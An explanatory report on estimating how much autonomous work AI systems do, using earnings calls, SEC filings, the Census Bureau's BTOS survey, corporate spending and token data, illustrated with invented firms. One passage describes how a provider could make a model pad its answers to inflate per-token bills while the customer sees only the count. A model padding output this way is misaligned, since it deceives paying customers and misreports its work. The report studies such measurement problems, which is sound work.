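# Measuring how much autonomous work AI does from indirect economic signals

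## What the economic signals are meant to measure

AI companies sell systems that write text and code, answer customers and, increasingly, take actions such as running programs, editing files and sending messages. People direct some of this work, and the systems do some of it on their own. Economists, governments and AI safety researchers want to know how much work AI systems do without human direction, but nobody publishes that figure. Statistical agencies count human employees, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no such count for AI, as the research group Epoch AI noted when it tried to estimate how many "digital workers" one AI company could deploy.

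Analysts work from economic data that other people collected for other reasons. These data include executives' statements to investors, a Census Bureau survey, corporate card payments, AI companies' revenue, and cloud companies' spending on data centers. Each is a proxy for how much autonomous work AI does, which analysts cannot measure directly.

People want to measure how much autonomous work AI does for different reasons. *Counting AI*, a proposal for official AI statistics from the Brookings think tank, mentions early warning of upheaval in particular occupations, telling productivity growth from weak demand, and planning for the power grid. Safety researchers worry more about oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that tests before release cannot fully show how agents will behave in use, because customers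 decide how much freedom to give them. Epoch AI is interested in growth because, if AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could expand about as fast as the stock of chips, and digital workers concentrated in AI research might speed up AI progress itself.

### Adoption, intensity and autonomy

"AI use" can mean three different quantities. The adoption rate is the share of firms or workers that use or pay for AI, however little. Deployment intensity is how much work AI does in a firm or an economy. Autonomous AI work is work that an AI system does from instruction to result without a person directing or approving the steps.

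Three invented firms show how using AI, using it intensively and having it work autonomously differ. Harbor Dental pays for four chat subscriptions, and the receptionist uses one of them to tidy up letters. Northgate Software has forty engineers who run a coding agent all day and approve every file it edits and every command it runs. Pell Freight gives the day's invoices to AI agents at six in the evening. By morning, the agents have matched invoices to shipments, emailed carriers about discrepancies and posted the results to the ledger, all unsupervised. All three firms would say they use AI, and Northgate probably uses it most intensively, but only Pell has a significant amount of autonomous AI work.

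In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) criticizes studies for describing firms as adopting AI, using it or investing in it almost interchangeably, and for rarely stating which of these their data record. Measured adoption rates also depend on the wording of the survey question. Castellacci cites a survey comparison in which 7% of US firms used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% used it in some business function.

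The share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to how intensively they use it. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of US customers of the payments company Ramp paid for AI in October 2026. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's internal records on companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, its workplace product. The amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted by June 2025, an increase that an adoption rate would not capture.

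In the same records, intensity rises with very little autonomy, since nearly all of that text came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than from agents. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual statistical review, reported that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but agent deployment was in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats adoption statistics as good evidence that AI use is spreading but not as proof that agents have transformed the firms concerned.

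Autonomy is also the hardest of the three to define. Anthropic treats it as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behavior, the user's supervision and the product's design, so the same model can have almost no autonomy at Northgate and a great deal at Pell. If a Pell clerk spot-checks the ledger the next day, the overnight work still counts as autonomous, because the clerk reviewed a result and directed no steps. An engineer who switches on automatic approval, watches the screen and steps in when something goes wrong is harder to classify. Under a literal reading of the definition, the steps the engineer let pass are autonomous, but a regulator interested in oversight might well disagree. Two analysts could therefore classify the same logs differently and report different shares of autonomous work.

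### Agents, tokens and bills

An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For measurement, it is better to leave autonomy out of the definition, because Northgate's coding tool, for example, is clearly an agent but does almost nothing on its own authority. Many people do include autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) calls definitions of agents nebulous, but notes that they tend to stress autonomy, goal-directedness and long, complex tasks.

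Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The user or the software sends input tokens to the model, and the model generates output tokens. Output includes "reasoning" tokens that the user pays for but never sees, so a short answer can be expensive.

A chat model reads a question and writes an answer. An agent works in steps, and after each one it sends the model everything so far (instructions, files, the history of its own actions), so the input keeps growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) reports research in which agentic coding tasks consumed about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code. Most of those tokens are text the model has already processed. Providers store this text and charge less to reuse it, and the reused tokens are called cached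 tokens. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) shows that in September 2026 cached tokens made up just under 90% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while newly generated text made up about 1%.

Customers whose software calls a model through an API usually pay by the token. People who use a chat window or a coding tool often pay a flat monthly subscription with usage limits. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, describes Google selling one new model both ways, through a metered API and through consumer plans at $99.99 and $199.99 a month.

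A subscription fee doesn't reflect how much the subscriber uses the AI. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) describes AI-assisted work done under a subscription and calculates that the same tokens would have cost about $18,000 at list price. Card records would show only the subscription fee.

### From data centers to finished work

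The money that companies put into AI turns into finished work in several steps, with some loss at each. Cloud companies make capital expenditures (capex) on data centers and chips. The chips provide computing capacity, which produces tokens. Customers pay for some of the tokens, and some of those tokens end up as finished work.

Much AI computing capacity isn't used to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing for research and training and half to serve users. The company that buys a chip is also often not the one that uses it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI separately modeled how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce, which is an upper limit on what they do produce, and found this supply much easier to estimate than future demand.

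Payments don't reliably track token use, because many people use AI for free and subscribers pay the same fee in busy and slack months. Even where each token has a price, prices vary widely by token type. In the coding experiments in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), with the agent on its low-effort setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost.

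Economic data are weakest on the last link, from tokens to finished work. An invoice lists the tokens used but doesn't show whether the agent solved the problem or whether someone threw the result away.

### Two identities

Two short equations keep the pieces apart:

spending = effective price × tokens

autonomous work = tokens × share used without human direction × work done per token

The effective price is the average that buyers pay per million tokens across all the models they use. It can fall even when no list price changes, because buyers move to cheaper models or reuse more cached text. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of an hour-long coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.50, or about $7.70 per million. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to $0.348, or about $5.35 per million, so the effective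 price is 30% lower for the same work.

The share used without human direction is the fraction of tokens that go to tasks nobody is steering. It is near zero at Northgate and more than half at Pell. Work done per token is usually measured in the time a person would have taken to do the same job. It should be averaged over the undirected tokens only, since a figure from supervised coding may not apply to overnight invoice processing.

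How much work AI does per token is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in September 2025, needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. It also converted tokens to work using the speed of human thought. Combining the two methods, it estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

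The estimate of autonomous work depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per hour of human work. Suppose, with invented numbers for the two invented firms, that Northgate uses 8 billion tokens a month and Pell uses 2 billion, and that 90% of Pell's are undirected. At one million tokens per hour of human work, Pell's agents do 1,800 hours of autonomous work a month, about the work of eleven full-time clerks. At 100,000 tokens per hour, they do 18,000 hours, the work of more than a hundred clerks. Northgate's figure is close to zero at either rate, though its AI bill is probably several times larger than Pell's.

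Together, the two identities imply that autonomous work equals spending divided by the effective price, times the undirected share, times work per token. Someone who knows only spending must guess the other three. Kharazian found that in October 2026, AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. If both figures cover roughly the same purchases, token use grew by more than a quarter that month.

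| Signal | Place on the chain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls and company filings | Off the chain: managers' accounts of use and plans | Adoption, loosely |
| BTOS, the Census Bureau's biweekly business survey | Off the chain: firms' answers about their use | Adoption |
| Corporate card and token spending | Payments, and tokens where usage is metered | Price × tokens, sometimes each separately |
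| AI companies' revenue | Payments, from the seller's side | Price × tokens |
| Cloud companies' capex | The start | A rough ceiling on later tokens |
| Weekly rhythm of token use | Tokens | Undirected share, by inference |
| Provider usage records | Tokens, and some of the work | Tokens and undirected share, for one company's products |

Nearly every row lacks a measure of work per token. Provider records come closest to giving one, because a company can have a model read its logs and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. In *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI does this for its coding agent Codex and warns that the estimates are directional rather than exact.

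Data on the undirected share are nearly as scarce, and token counts don't measure it. Ramp describes cached tokens as a proxy for agentic AI use, which is reasonable as long as "agentic" isn't taken to mean "autonomous". Northgate's engineers, for example, generate billions of cached tokens while approving everything. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, a note written with Kharazian, Stevens (2026) concluded from weekly usage patterns that employees still start and supervise most AI use, even though token volume among Ramp's customers was still growing.

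### Four questions for any signal

The ChatGPT Enterprise records that Chatterji and colleagues used leave out personal accounts, API customers and everyone who buys from a competitor. They would not include Pell Freight if it built its overnight system on an API, even though Pell is the firm that matters most for measuring autonomy.

Economic signals also change for reasons other than AI use. Price cuts change spending. Token totals depend on the counting rule. If cached tokens are left out, the agent total on OpenRouter falls to about a tenth of its size. Exchange rates, accounting rules and the news cycle each affect some of the signals.

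Some economic signals arrive well after the work they are meant to measure. Chatterji and colleagues published in August 2026 on usage up to March, which is quick for research but slow for a warning. Delay matters most for a trigger, a rule under which a legal or policy step follows when a measured number crosses a set level. Capital spending has the opposite problem, because it comes long before the work it is supposed to indicate, and that work may never happen.

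Sellers who bill by the token earn more when a model produces more tokens. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) sets out how a dishonest provider could make a model produce longer answers than it needs to, while the customer sees only the answer and the reported count. Buyers would also have a motive to change the figures once a rule depended on the undirected share. Pell could then pay one clerk to click "approve" on each batch of invoices without reading them, and its recorded autonomous work would drop to zero.

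## AI in earnings calls and annual reports

US listed companies report results every three months, and most large ones then hold an earnings call, a webcast on which the chief executive and chief financial officer read prepared remarks and answer questions from stock analysts. Each company also files an annual Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The 10-K contains audited accounts, a description of the business and a list of the risks it faces. Anyone can search many years of both kinds of text, so they are an easy place to look for signs of AI use.

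Executives have more legal reason to be careful in the 10-K than on the earnings call. The SEC's general antifraud rule covers false statements in both if they would matter to a reasonable investor and the speaker made them knowingly or recklessly. For the 10-K, the two top executives must also certify that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Investors can also sue over misleading statements in filed documents under a provision that doesn't cover remarks on a call. Forecasts carry less legal risk in either place, because a 1995 law largely protects them if the company adds suitable warnings. An executive who predicts that agents will soon process most insurance claims therefore takes much less risk than one who tells investors that agents already do.

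Shareholders sue companies for leaving a risk out of the 10-K but almost never for including one, so a company that uses no AI may still write several paragraphs about AI in its risk section.

### Counting the calls that mention AI

The best-known count comes from the financial data company FactSet, where John Butters searches the call transcripts of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US listed companies, for the term "AI". *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2025) found it on 306 calls about the third quarter of 2025. *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited "AI"* (Butters, 2026) found it on 331 of 485 calls, or 68%, for the fourth quarter. A new *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026) reported another record for the next quarter, 337 of 498 calls, but the share was still 68%.

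A call that mentions AI once counts the same as a call that mentions it fifty times. In information technology, 97% of companies' first-quarter calls mentioned AI, so the count can hardly rise there, even if those companies use much more AI.

The number of S&P 500 companies citing AI on earnings calls has also fallen when AI use almost certainly didn't. Butters (2025), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Earnings Calls*, counted 241 for the last quarter of 2024, and FactSet counted 210 for the next quarter, a drop of 13%. Executives probably said less about AI because analysts wanted to hear about President Trump's new tariffs. The word "uncertainty" came up on 415 of the calls for the quarter when the count fell and on 201 two quarters later, according to Butters' figures in Estrada (2025), *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade*. FactSet's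 count of companies citing AI also fell in 2023, to 152 from 180 a quarter earlier.

### Companies that give numbers

*Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's analysis of earnings calls for the fourth quarter of 2025. On these calls, 70% of S&P 500 management teams discussed AI and 54% tied it to productivity and efficiency, but only 10% (about 50 companies) quantified its effect on a specific use case and 1% (about five) quantified its effect on earnings. According to Sherwood News, the two newcomers to the 1% were the financial data company S&P Global and Ecolab, which sells water treatment and cleaning products.

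By the second quarter of 2026 the shares were 11% and 2%, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026), so perhaps five more companies had joined each group. The same Goldman note reports that the median Ramp customer's monthly AI spending per employee rose from $5 in January to $12 in July. Ramp's customers are mostly smaller than S&P 500 companies, so the two trends needn't match. Still, if the number of companies that quantify AI's effects even roughly tracked how intensively companies use AI, it should have risen more.

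The companies that gave task-level figures in the fourth-quarter season reported a median productivity gain of around 30%, mostly in customer support and software development. This is probably higher than the typical gain, because a company with a disappointing result has no reason to announce it. In August Goldman found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in earnings growth between the companies that quantified gains and the rest. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) similarly finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls, but that the effects aren't clear in aggregate data.

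Morgan Stanley found that 25% of S&P 500 companies mentioned at least one quantifiable impact from AI on calls in the first three months of 2026, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real*. Goldman got 10% from largely the same calls.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each bank counted. Goldman required a figure for AI's effect on productivity in a specific use case, while Morgan Stanley seems to have accepted any quantifiable benefit. A later Morgan Stanley note again found 25%, and The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* points out that the bank counted companies that cited measurable benefits, whether or not they published the measurement. A company whose executive claimed AI had "measurably" shortened customer calls, without giving a figure, might therefore count for Morgan Stanley but not for Goldman.

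Morgan Stanley also had an AI model read the transcripts, so its result depends on how that model handled vague cases. Many cases are vague because, as Goldman's analysts found, companies often group AI with broader automation projects, which makes the effect of AI alone hard to isolate. A law covering "companies reporting measurable benefits from AI" would apply to about 50 companies by Goldman's method and 125 by Morgan Stanley's.

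### How much of the text describes AI in use

In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) asked how much of what companies write about AI describes AI they already use. Karasan collected 33,064 SEC filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point in that period. The filings include 10-Ks, quarterly reports and the current reports that carry earnings press releases, but not transcripts of earnings calls. A keyword search of about 22.9 million sentences found 26,279 passages about AI, each consisting of one sentence and its neighbors.

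Karasan labeled a passage "operational" only if the filing company itself was the user, the passage identified an AI technology and its purpose, and the use was current or complete. For example, the label covers a company's use of machine learning to route customer requests but not its plans to build such a system. Karasan ran a small open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each passage three times and kept the operational label only if at least two runs produced it with overlapping supporting text.

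The model labeled 3,049 passages operational, or 11.60%. Karasan corrected this count using a human annotator's labels for 1,000 passages, and estimated that about 590 of the model's operational labels were wrong and that it had missed about 1,886 operational passages. The corrected total is 4,345, or 16.53% of all passages (95% confidence interval 14.03% to 19.03%).

In the correction, each checked passage represents the unchecked ones like it. The largest group was 22,703 passages that the model did not label operational in any of its three readings. The annotator checked 350 of them, so each one found to be operational added about 65 to the total on average.

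Karasan then compared the years before and after the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3 |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3 |
| Operational share | 25.76% | 13.45% | 0.52 |

Operational passages, which describe AI in use, grew 3.3-fold while all AI passages grew 6.3-fold, so the operational share fell from 25.76% to about 13.4% (3.3 / 6.3 ≈ 0.52, and 0.52 × 25.76% ≈ 13.4%). Of the 156 AI passages that companies added per 100 filings, only about 17 (11%) described AI in use. If the share had stayed at 25.76%, the later period would have had about 48 operational passages per 100 filings instead of 25.

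Most of the extra text fell into a mixed category of general and uncertain passages, which includes comments on the market and standard warnings about risk. The shares of passages about plans and pilot projects did not rise. Operational passages, which describe AI in use, rose from 0.3 to 1.3 in the average 10-K, while all AI passages rose from 1.2 to 8.4. Karasan calls this dilution, as opposed to displacement, in which talk would have replaced reports of use.

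Mentions of AI appear to have increased before operational passages did. In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings while operational passages stayed at about 9. Operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Using mentions to measure use would therefore have put the surge about a year too early. The exact timing is uncertain because the annual figures depend more on the language model than the totals do.

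The small model missed almost half of the operational passages, but these errors matter less than one might expect because the corrected estimates for the two main periods depend only on the human labels.

The human labels are a bigger concern than the model. One annotator produced them, and an AI-assisted review later changed 126 values across 68 of the first 200 passages. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not labeling error. The estimate of 1,886 missed passages is probably extrapolated from only two or three dozen that the annotator found, so misjudging five of them could change it by about 325 passages, or 1.2 percentage points.

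Errors from the keyword search are harder to correct. Karasan confirmed that the search found the listed terms but didn't measure how much AI text used other words. If companies increasingly refer to AI tools by product name, the search would miss some of the growth in reported use. Several passages can also describe the same application. Some passages describe AI in a product the company sells, which isn't evidence about work inside the company.

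### Scoring whole companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT's FutureTech group, scores each company for each year from 2016 to 2025. The researchers took the paragraphs with AI keywords from each 10-K and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score them from 1 to 5. Their examples come from 2024.

| Score | What the 10-K shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current adoption: no mention of AI, or only as a risk or industry trend | Everest: AI rules may raise compliance costs |
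| 2 | Exploring AI or building capacity | Best Buy: training staff in AI |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes, without emphasis on financial results | Fiserv: customer service and fraud prevention |
| 4 | AI in production, with explicit financial expectations | FedEx: AI in an efficiency program |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and financial performance | Meta: content ranking and advertising tools |

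In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5, 10% scored 4, and 18% scored 1. In 2022, 5% scored 4 or 5. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 in 2025. No bank scored 5, while 70% of software and services companies did.

A company can score 5 without AI doing much of its work. Amphenol, which makes electrical connectors, went from 1 in 2023 to 4 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. It sells heavily to data centers, so its score probably reflects customers building AI rather than its own use of AI in its factories and offices.

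The scores also vary more from year to year than real adoption plausibly would. Best Buy scored 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3 from 2021 to 2025, and Chipotle fell from 4 in 2018 to 1 in 2020. The full list gives Best Buy a 1 for 2024, although the paper uses Best Buy in that year as an example of a 2. Best Buy more likely changed the wording of its 10-Ks than abandoned AI and took it up again.

To check their scores, Yu and colleagues compared each industry's average score with the share of its businesses that reported using AI to produce goods or services in the Census Bureau's BTOS survey in 2023 and 2024. The correlation was 0.76. In the information sector, for example, the average score was about 3.3 and about 18% of surveyed businesses used AI. A similar comparison with Ramp's adoption figures gave a correlation of 0.87 for 2025.

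The correlation is good evidence that the scores rank industries sensibly. It can't confirm the 11%, because it doesn't depend on levels and would still be 0.76 if every BTOS share were half as large. It also doesn't test individual companies, so Amphenol's score could be badly wrong without much effect on an industry average. Because it pools two years, it doesn't show whether the scores rise when use rises.

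Yu and colleagues designed the rubric to separate deep adoption from hype, but the comparison with BTOS can't test whether it does. Industries that use more AI also talk about it more, so a plain count of mentions would probably correlate well with BTOS too. The survey question about use was yes-or-no, so even a perfect correlation would have validated the scores only as a measure of adoption.

### Exaggeration and silence

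"AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a company has or uses. The main US evidence is a 2025 study by Li, which Wen and Guo (2026) summarize in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*. Li found that a company's past talk about AI barely predicted its later hiring of AI staff. Talk was associated with higher share prices around earnings releases, but over the following 180 trading days only real AI investment was associated with gains.

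Wen and Guo found a similar gap among Chinese listed companies between 2018 and mid-2025. They measured talk by multiplying the frequency of AI keywords in financial reports by an AI model's rating of how exaggerated the company's investor slides were. They measured action through patents, AI-related intangible assets and the pay of key technical staff. Talk didn't predict action, which is less surprising than Li's result because Wen and Guo's measure of talk includes exaggeration.

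Both studies test for signs that a company builds AI. A company that buys agents through an API needs no patents and few AI specialists, so it could appear to be exaggerating its AI use even if agents did much of its work. Pell Freight, the invented firm with overnight invoice agents, would be misclassified under both tests if its managers promoted its use of those agents.

Companies that mention AI on earnings calls don't consistently see larger share price gains than those that don't. Butters found that S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI on their fourth-quarter calls gained 1.5% on average between the end of 2025 and March 10, against 5.6% for the others. A quarter later, companies that mentioned AI had gained 12.7% since the end of March, against 2.6% for the others.

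Regulators have brought cases over the most clearly false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for people to take orders, when people still had to step in on most of them. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that overseas contractors manually completed purchases that investors thought AI was making. None of these cases concerned a large company's vague claims about internal productivity, which are much harder to prove false.

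Companies also leave AI use out of their annual reports. Morgan Stanley cited the tobacco company Altria as an example of measurable benefit from AI because it reported halving the time needed to create marketing content. Yet Altria's 10-Ks scored 1 every year from 2016 to 2025. Apple also scored 1 every year, although its phones have had face recognition since 2017 and Morgan Stanley listed it as an AI adopter. Yu and colleagues took Apple's scores as a sign that it lags its peers.

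Companies can leave AI use out of their annual reports because a 10-K only has to cover what is material to investors. Goldman's strategists estimated the cost of running AI models at under 0.5% of S&P 500 companies' revenue, and a company could hand a whole back-office function to AI agents without materially changing its accounts. It might also describe the result as "process automation", which an AI keyword search could miss, or prefer not to discuss it while cutting jobs. Researchers can check exaggerated claims against hiring or patents, but they can't find undisclosed AI use by searching the text, so the size of this bias is unknown.

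### Whether the text says anything about autonomy

None of these measures shows who directed the work. Karasan's example, machine learning that routes customer requests, would qualify whether or not a clerk approved each decision. A company with a score of 5 could operate like Northgate Software, where engineers approve everything the coding agent does.

Bank of America told investors that AI "saves us about 2,000 people" who would otherwise write code. At 160 hours a month each, that is about 320,000 hours of human work a month, an estimate of deployment intensity that requires no assumption about tokens. But the figure would be the same whether or not the bank's programmers reviewed every line, so it doesn't measure how autonomously the AI works. Hasbro gave some information about who directs the work. It credited AI-assisted design with cutting the time from concept to prototype by roughly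 80%, and added that people still decide which products to make.

Presto and Nate made explicit claims about autonomy, and regulators called those claims false. Companies have the strongest reason to describe autonomy, and to overstate it, when they are selling it. Companies that only use autonomous systems have no duty to describe how closely they supervise them.

A researcher could add a question about human approval to an audit like Karasan's with little extra work. Most passages would probably be coded as unclear, since the average 10-K in 2023–2025 had little more than one passage about AI in use. For now, a regulator can use earnings calls and annual reports to choose which companies to question about autonomous work, but not to measure how much of it there is.

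## The Census Bureau's survey of business AI use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) provides the closest thing the United States has to an official AI adoption rate. Companies choose what to tell investors about AI, but the survey uses a fixed question and includes businesses of every size, most of which will never hold an earnings call. The Bureau runs the survey every two weeks and publishes the answers about three weeks after each two-week period.

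### Who answers

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of about 200,000. The bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the survey every twelve weeks for a year. Answering is voluntary, and about 20,000 businesses reply in a typical two-week period, roughly one in ten of those contacted.

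Some kinds of firm reply less often than others, so the bureau gives their replies more weight. It adjusts by state and firm size, then by sector and firm size. These weights can't correct for differences the bureau doesn't observe. For example, the published rate is too high if owners who use AI are more willing to fill in online forms, but nobody knows whether they are. The weighting also uses only three size classes, and the largest is 20 or more employees, so a firm of 25 people can stand in for one of 25,000.

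BTOS covers nearly all private nonfarm businesses with employees. It therefore excludes a company that consists of one owner and a set of AI agents, with nobody on the payroll.

Consecutive readings come from different panels, and they fluctuate. The national rate of AI use went from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% two weeks later and back to 18.9% by early March. It's unlikely that many firms stopped using AI for a month. Averaging six readings, one from each panel, gives a steadier figure.

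### One question, three wordings

In September 2023, the bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" "in the last two weeks". The question listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Respondents could answer yes, no or don't know. At first 3.7% said yes, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

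The bureau had written the question to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. That made sense in 2023, but by 2025 a lot of office AI use was for such tasks, and Ramp argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the official rate was implausibly low. The last rate under this wording, collected by October 5, 2025, was about 10%.

A federal shutdown then stopped the survey for six weeks. When it resumed on November 17, the bureau was asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the first reading was 17.3%. Under the old wording the rate had been rising by about four percentage points a year, so about half a point of the jump is probably real growth during the gap, and the rest is due to the new wording. The rewording alone would have pushed the rate past a legal threshold of, say, 15%.

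Analysts can't join the two series, because no fortnight has a reading under both wordings. Multiplying the old figures by a constant doesn't work either, since the size of the jump depended on the industry. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that measured use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The difference is plausible if many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the factory floor.

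In November 2025 The Economist estimated from the old series that the employment-weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at firms of more than 250 people, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". By then the bureau was using the new question, under which large firms' use has risen steeply. The old series ended too soon to show whether the dip was noise or large firms had pulled back for a few months.

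The wording changed again in the collection that began on October 19, 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" and to note that this was formerly called AI. The bureau also gave new examples, including generative SI for coding and virtual SI agents for customer service.

This second change seems to have had little effect. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the bureau's releases by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the last two-week period under the AI wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% under the SI wording, the latter for the two weeks to November 1, 2026. The panels that gave the last two figures had reported 21.8% and 22.4% twelve weeks earlier, so both rose by about 2.5 points. That is within the range of twelve-week rises, 2.1 to 3.2 points,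 for the four periods before the change. The new wording could still have had a small effect in either direction.

### Size and sector

Willison averaged the six readings up to October 4, 2026, for each class of firm size:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

In February the figure for the largest firms had been about 30%. Reported AI use rises with firm size partly because a firm counts as a yes if even one person used AI in the past two weeks, and a firm with 5,000 employees is more likely to have such a person than a firm with five.

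AI use varies more by sector than by business size. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. At the end of 2025, Allen found a rate of only 8% in accommodation and food services. The sector figures exclude businesses that operate in more than one sector, which the national rate includes, so they omit many of the largest and most diversified companies.

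### What firms use AI for

From November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026, the bureau added a long set of AI questions to the form, which then took about 20 minutes to complete. Each of the six panels received the longer form once, and about 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers at three levels: whether the firm uses AI, in which functions, and for which of its workers' tasks.

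In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions on the form. Sales and marketing was the most common at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common, which is a reason to doubt that many firms ran anything like Pell Freight's overnight agents last winter.

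Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment. Where they used generative AI, the most common uses were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analyzing documents (47%). More firms reported AI use by their workers than by the firm itself. Some of the difference is real, since Bonney and colleagues found firms whose employees used AI without formal adoption. But the question about the firm's own use covers two weeks and the question about workers covers six months, so a firm whose staff tried a chatbot in September could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

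Of the firms using AI, 66% used it only to help employees with tasks they already did. Of the firms that had handed tasks over to AI, 71% had handed over a small number. Only 2% reported that AI had reduced employment, and Tabarrok notes that 2.3% reported an increase. Two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI, 2.6% reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that firms using AI in more functions, or investing more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to have cut jobs. After controlling for both factors, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to cuts. The number of functions using AI is therefore probably a better indicator of autonomous work than the number of worker tasks, though a correlation across firms in one winter is weak evidence.

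### Counting firms or counting employees

The gap between 18% and 32% involves no disagreement about the facts. Suppose a town has ten businesses with 100 employees between them:

| Business | Employees | Uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance agency | 25 | Yes |
| Design studio | 5 | Yes |
| Builder | 35 | No |
| Seven shops | 5 each | No |

Two of ten businesses use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 20%. Those two employ 30 of the 100 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 30%. The second figure counts all 30 of those workers, though perhaps only four people at the agency and one at the studio use AI.

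The employment-weighted rate can fall when AI does more work by itself. Suppose the insurance agency gives its claims processing to agents and lets 15 of its 25 people go, and they don't find other work in town. The agency and the studio now employ 15 of the town's 85 workers, so the employment-weighted rate falls from 30% to about 18%, while the firm-weighted rate stays at 20%. Since so few firms report job cuts, this can't have distorted the national figures much yet, but the distortion would grow as autonomous work increased.

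### Agents and supervision

The questionnaire for the supplement, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), has no question about whether AI worked without supervision. It mentions "virtual agents" only in its list of examples of AI, and the phrase could describe a scripted chatbot as well as an agent that issues refunds without human approval. Several questions are about what employees used AI "to assist" with, and so assume that a person is in charge.

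The bureau came closest when it asked whether AI had performed a task that an employee used to do and, if so, whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. Pell Freight would answer yes. Northgate Software, whose engineers approve every step, would probably answer that AI supplements their work. The question would separate these two invented firms, but it would also count a company where AI matches invoices and a clerk approves each match. It would miss an agent doing something no employee ever did, which is a separate option on the form.

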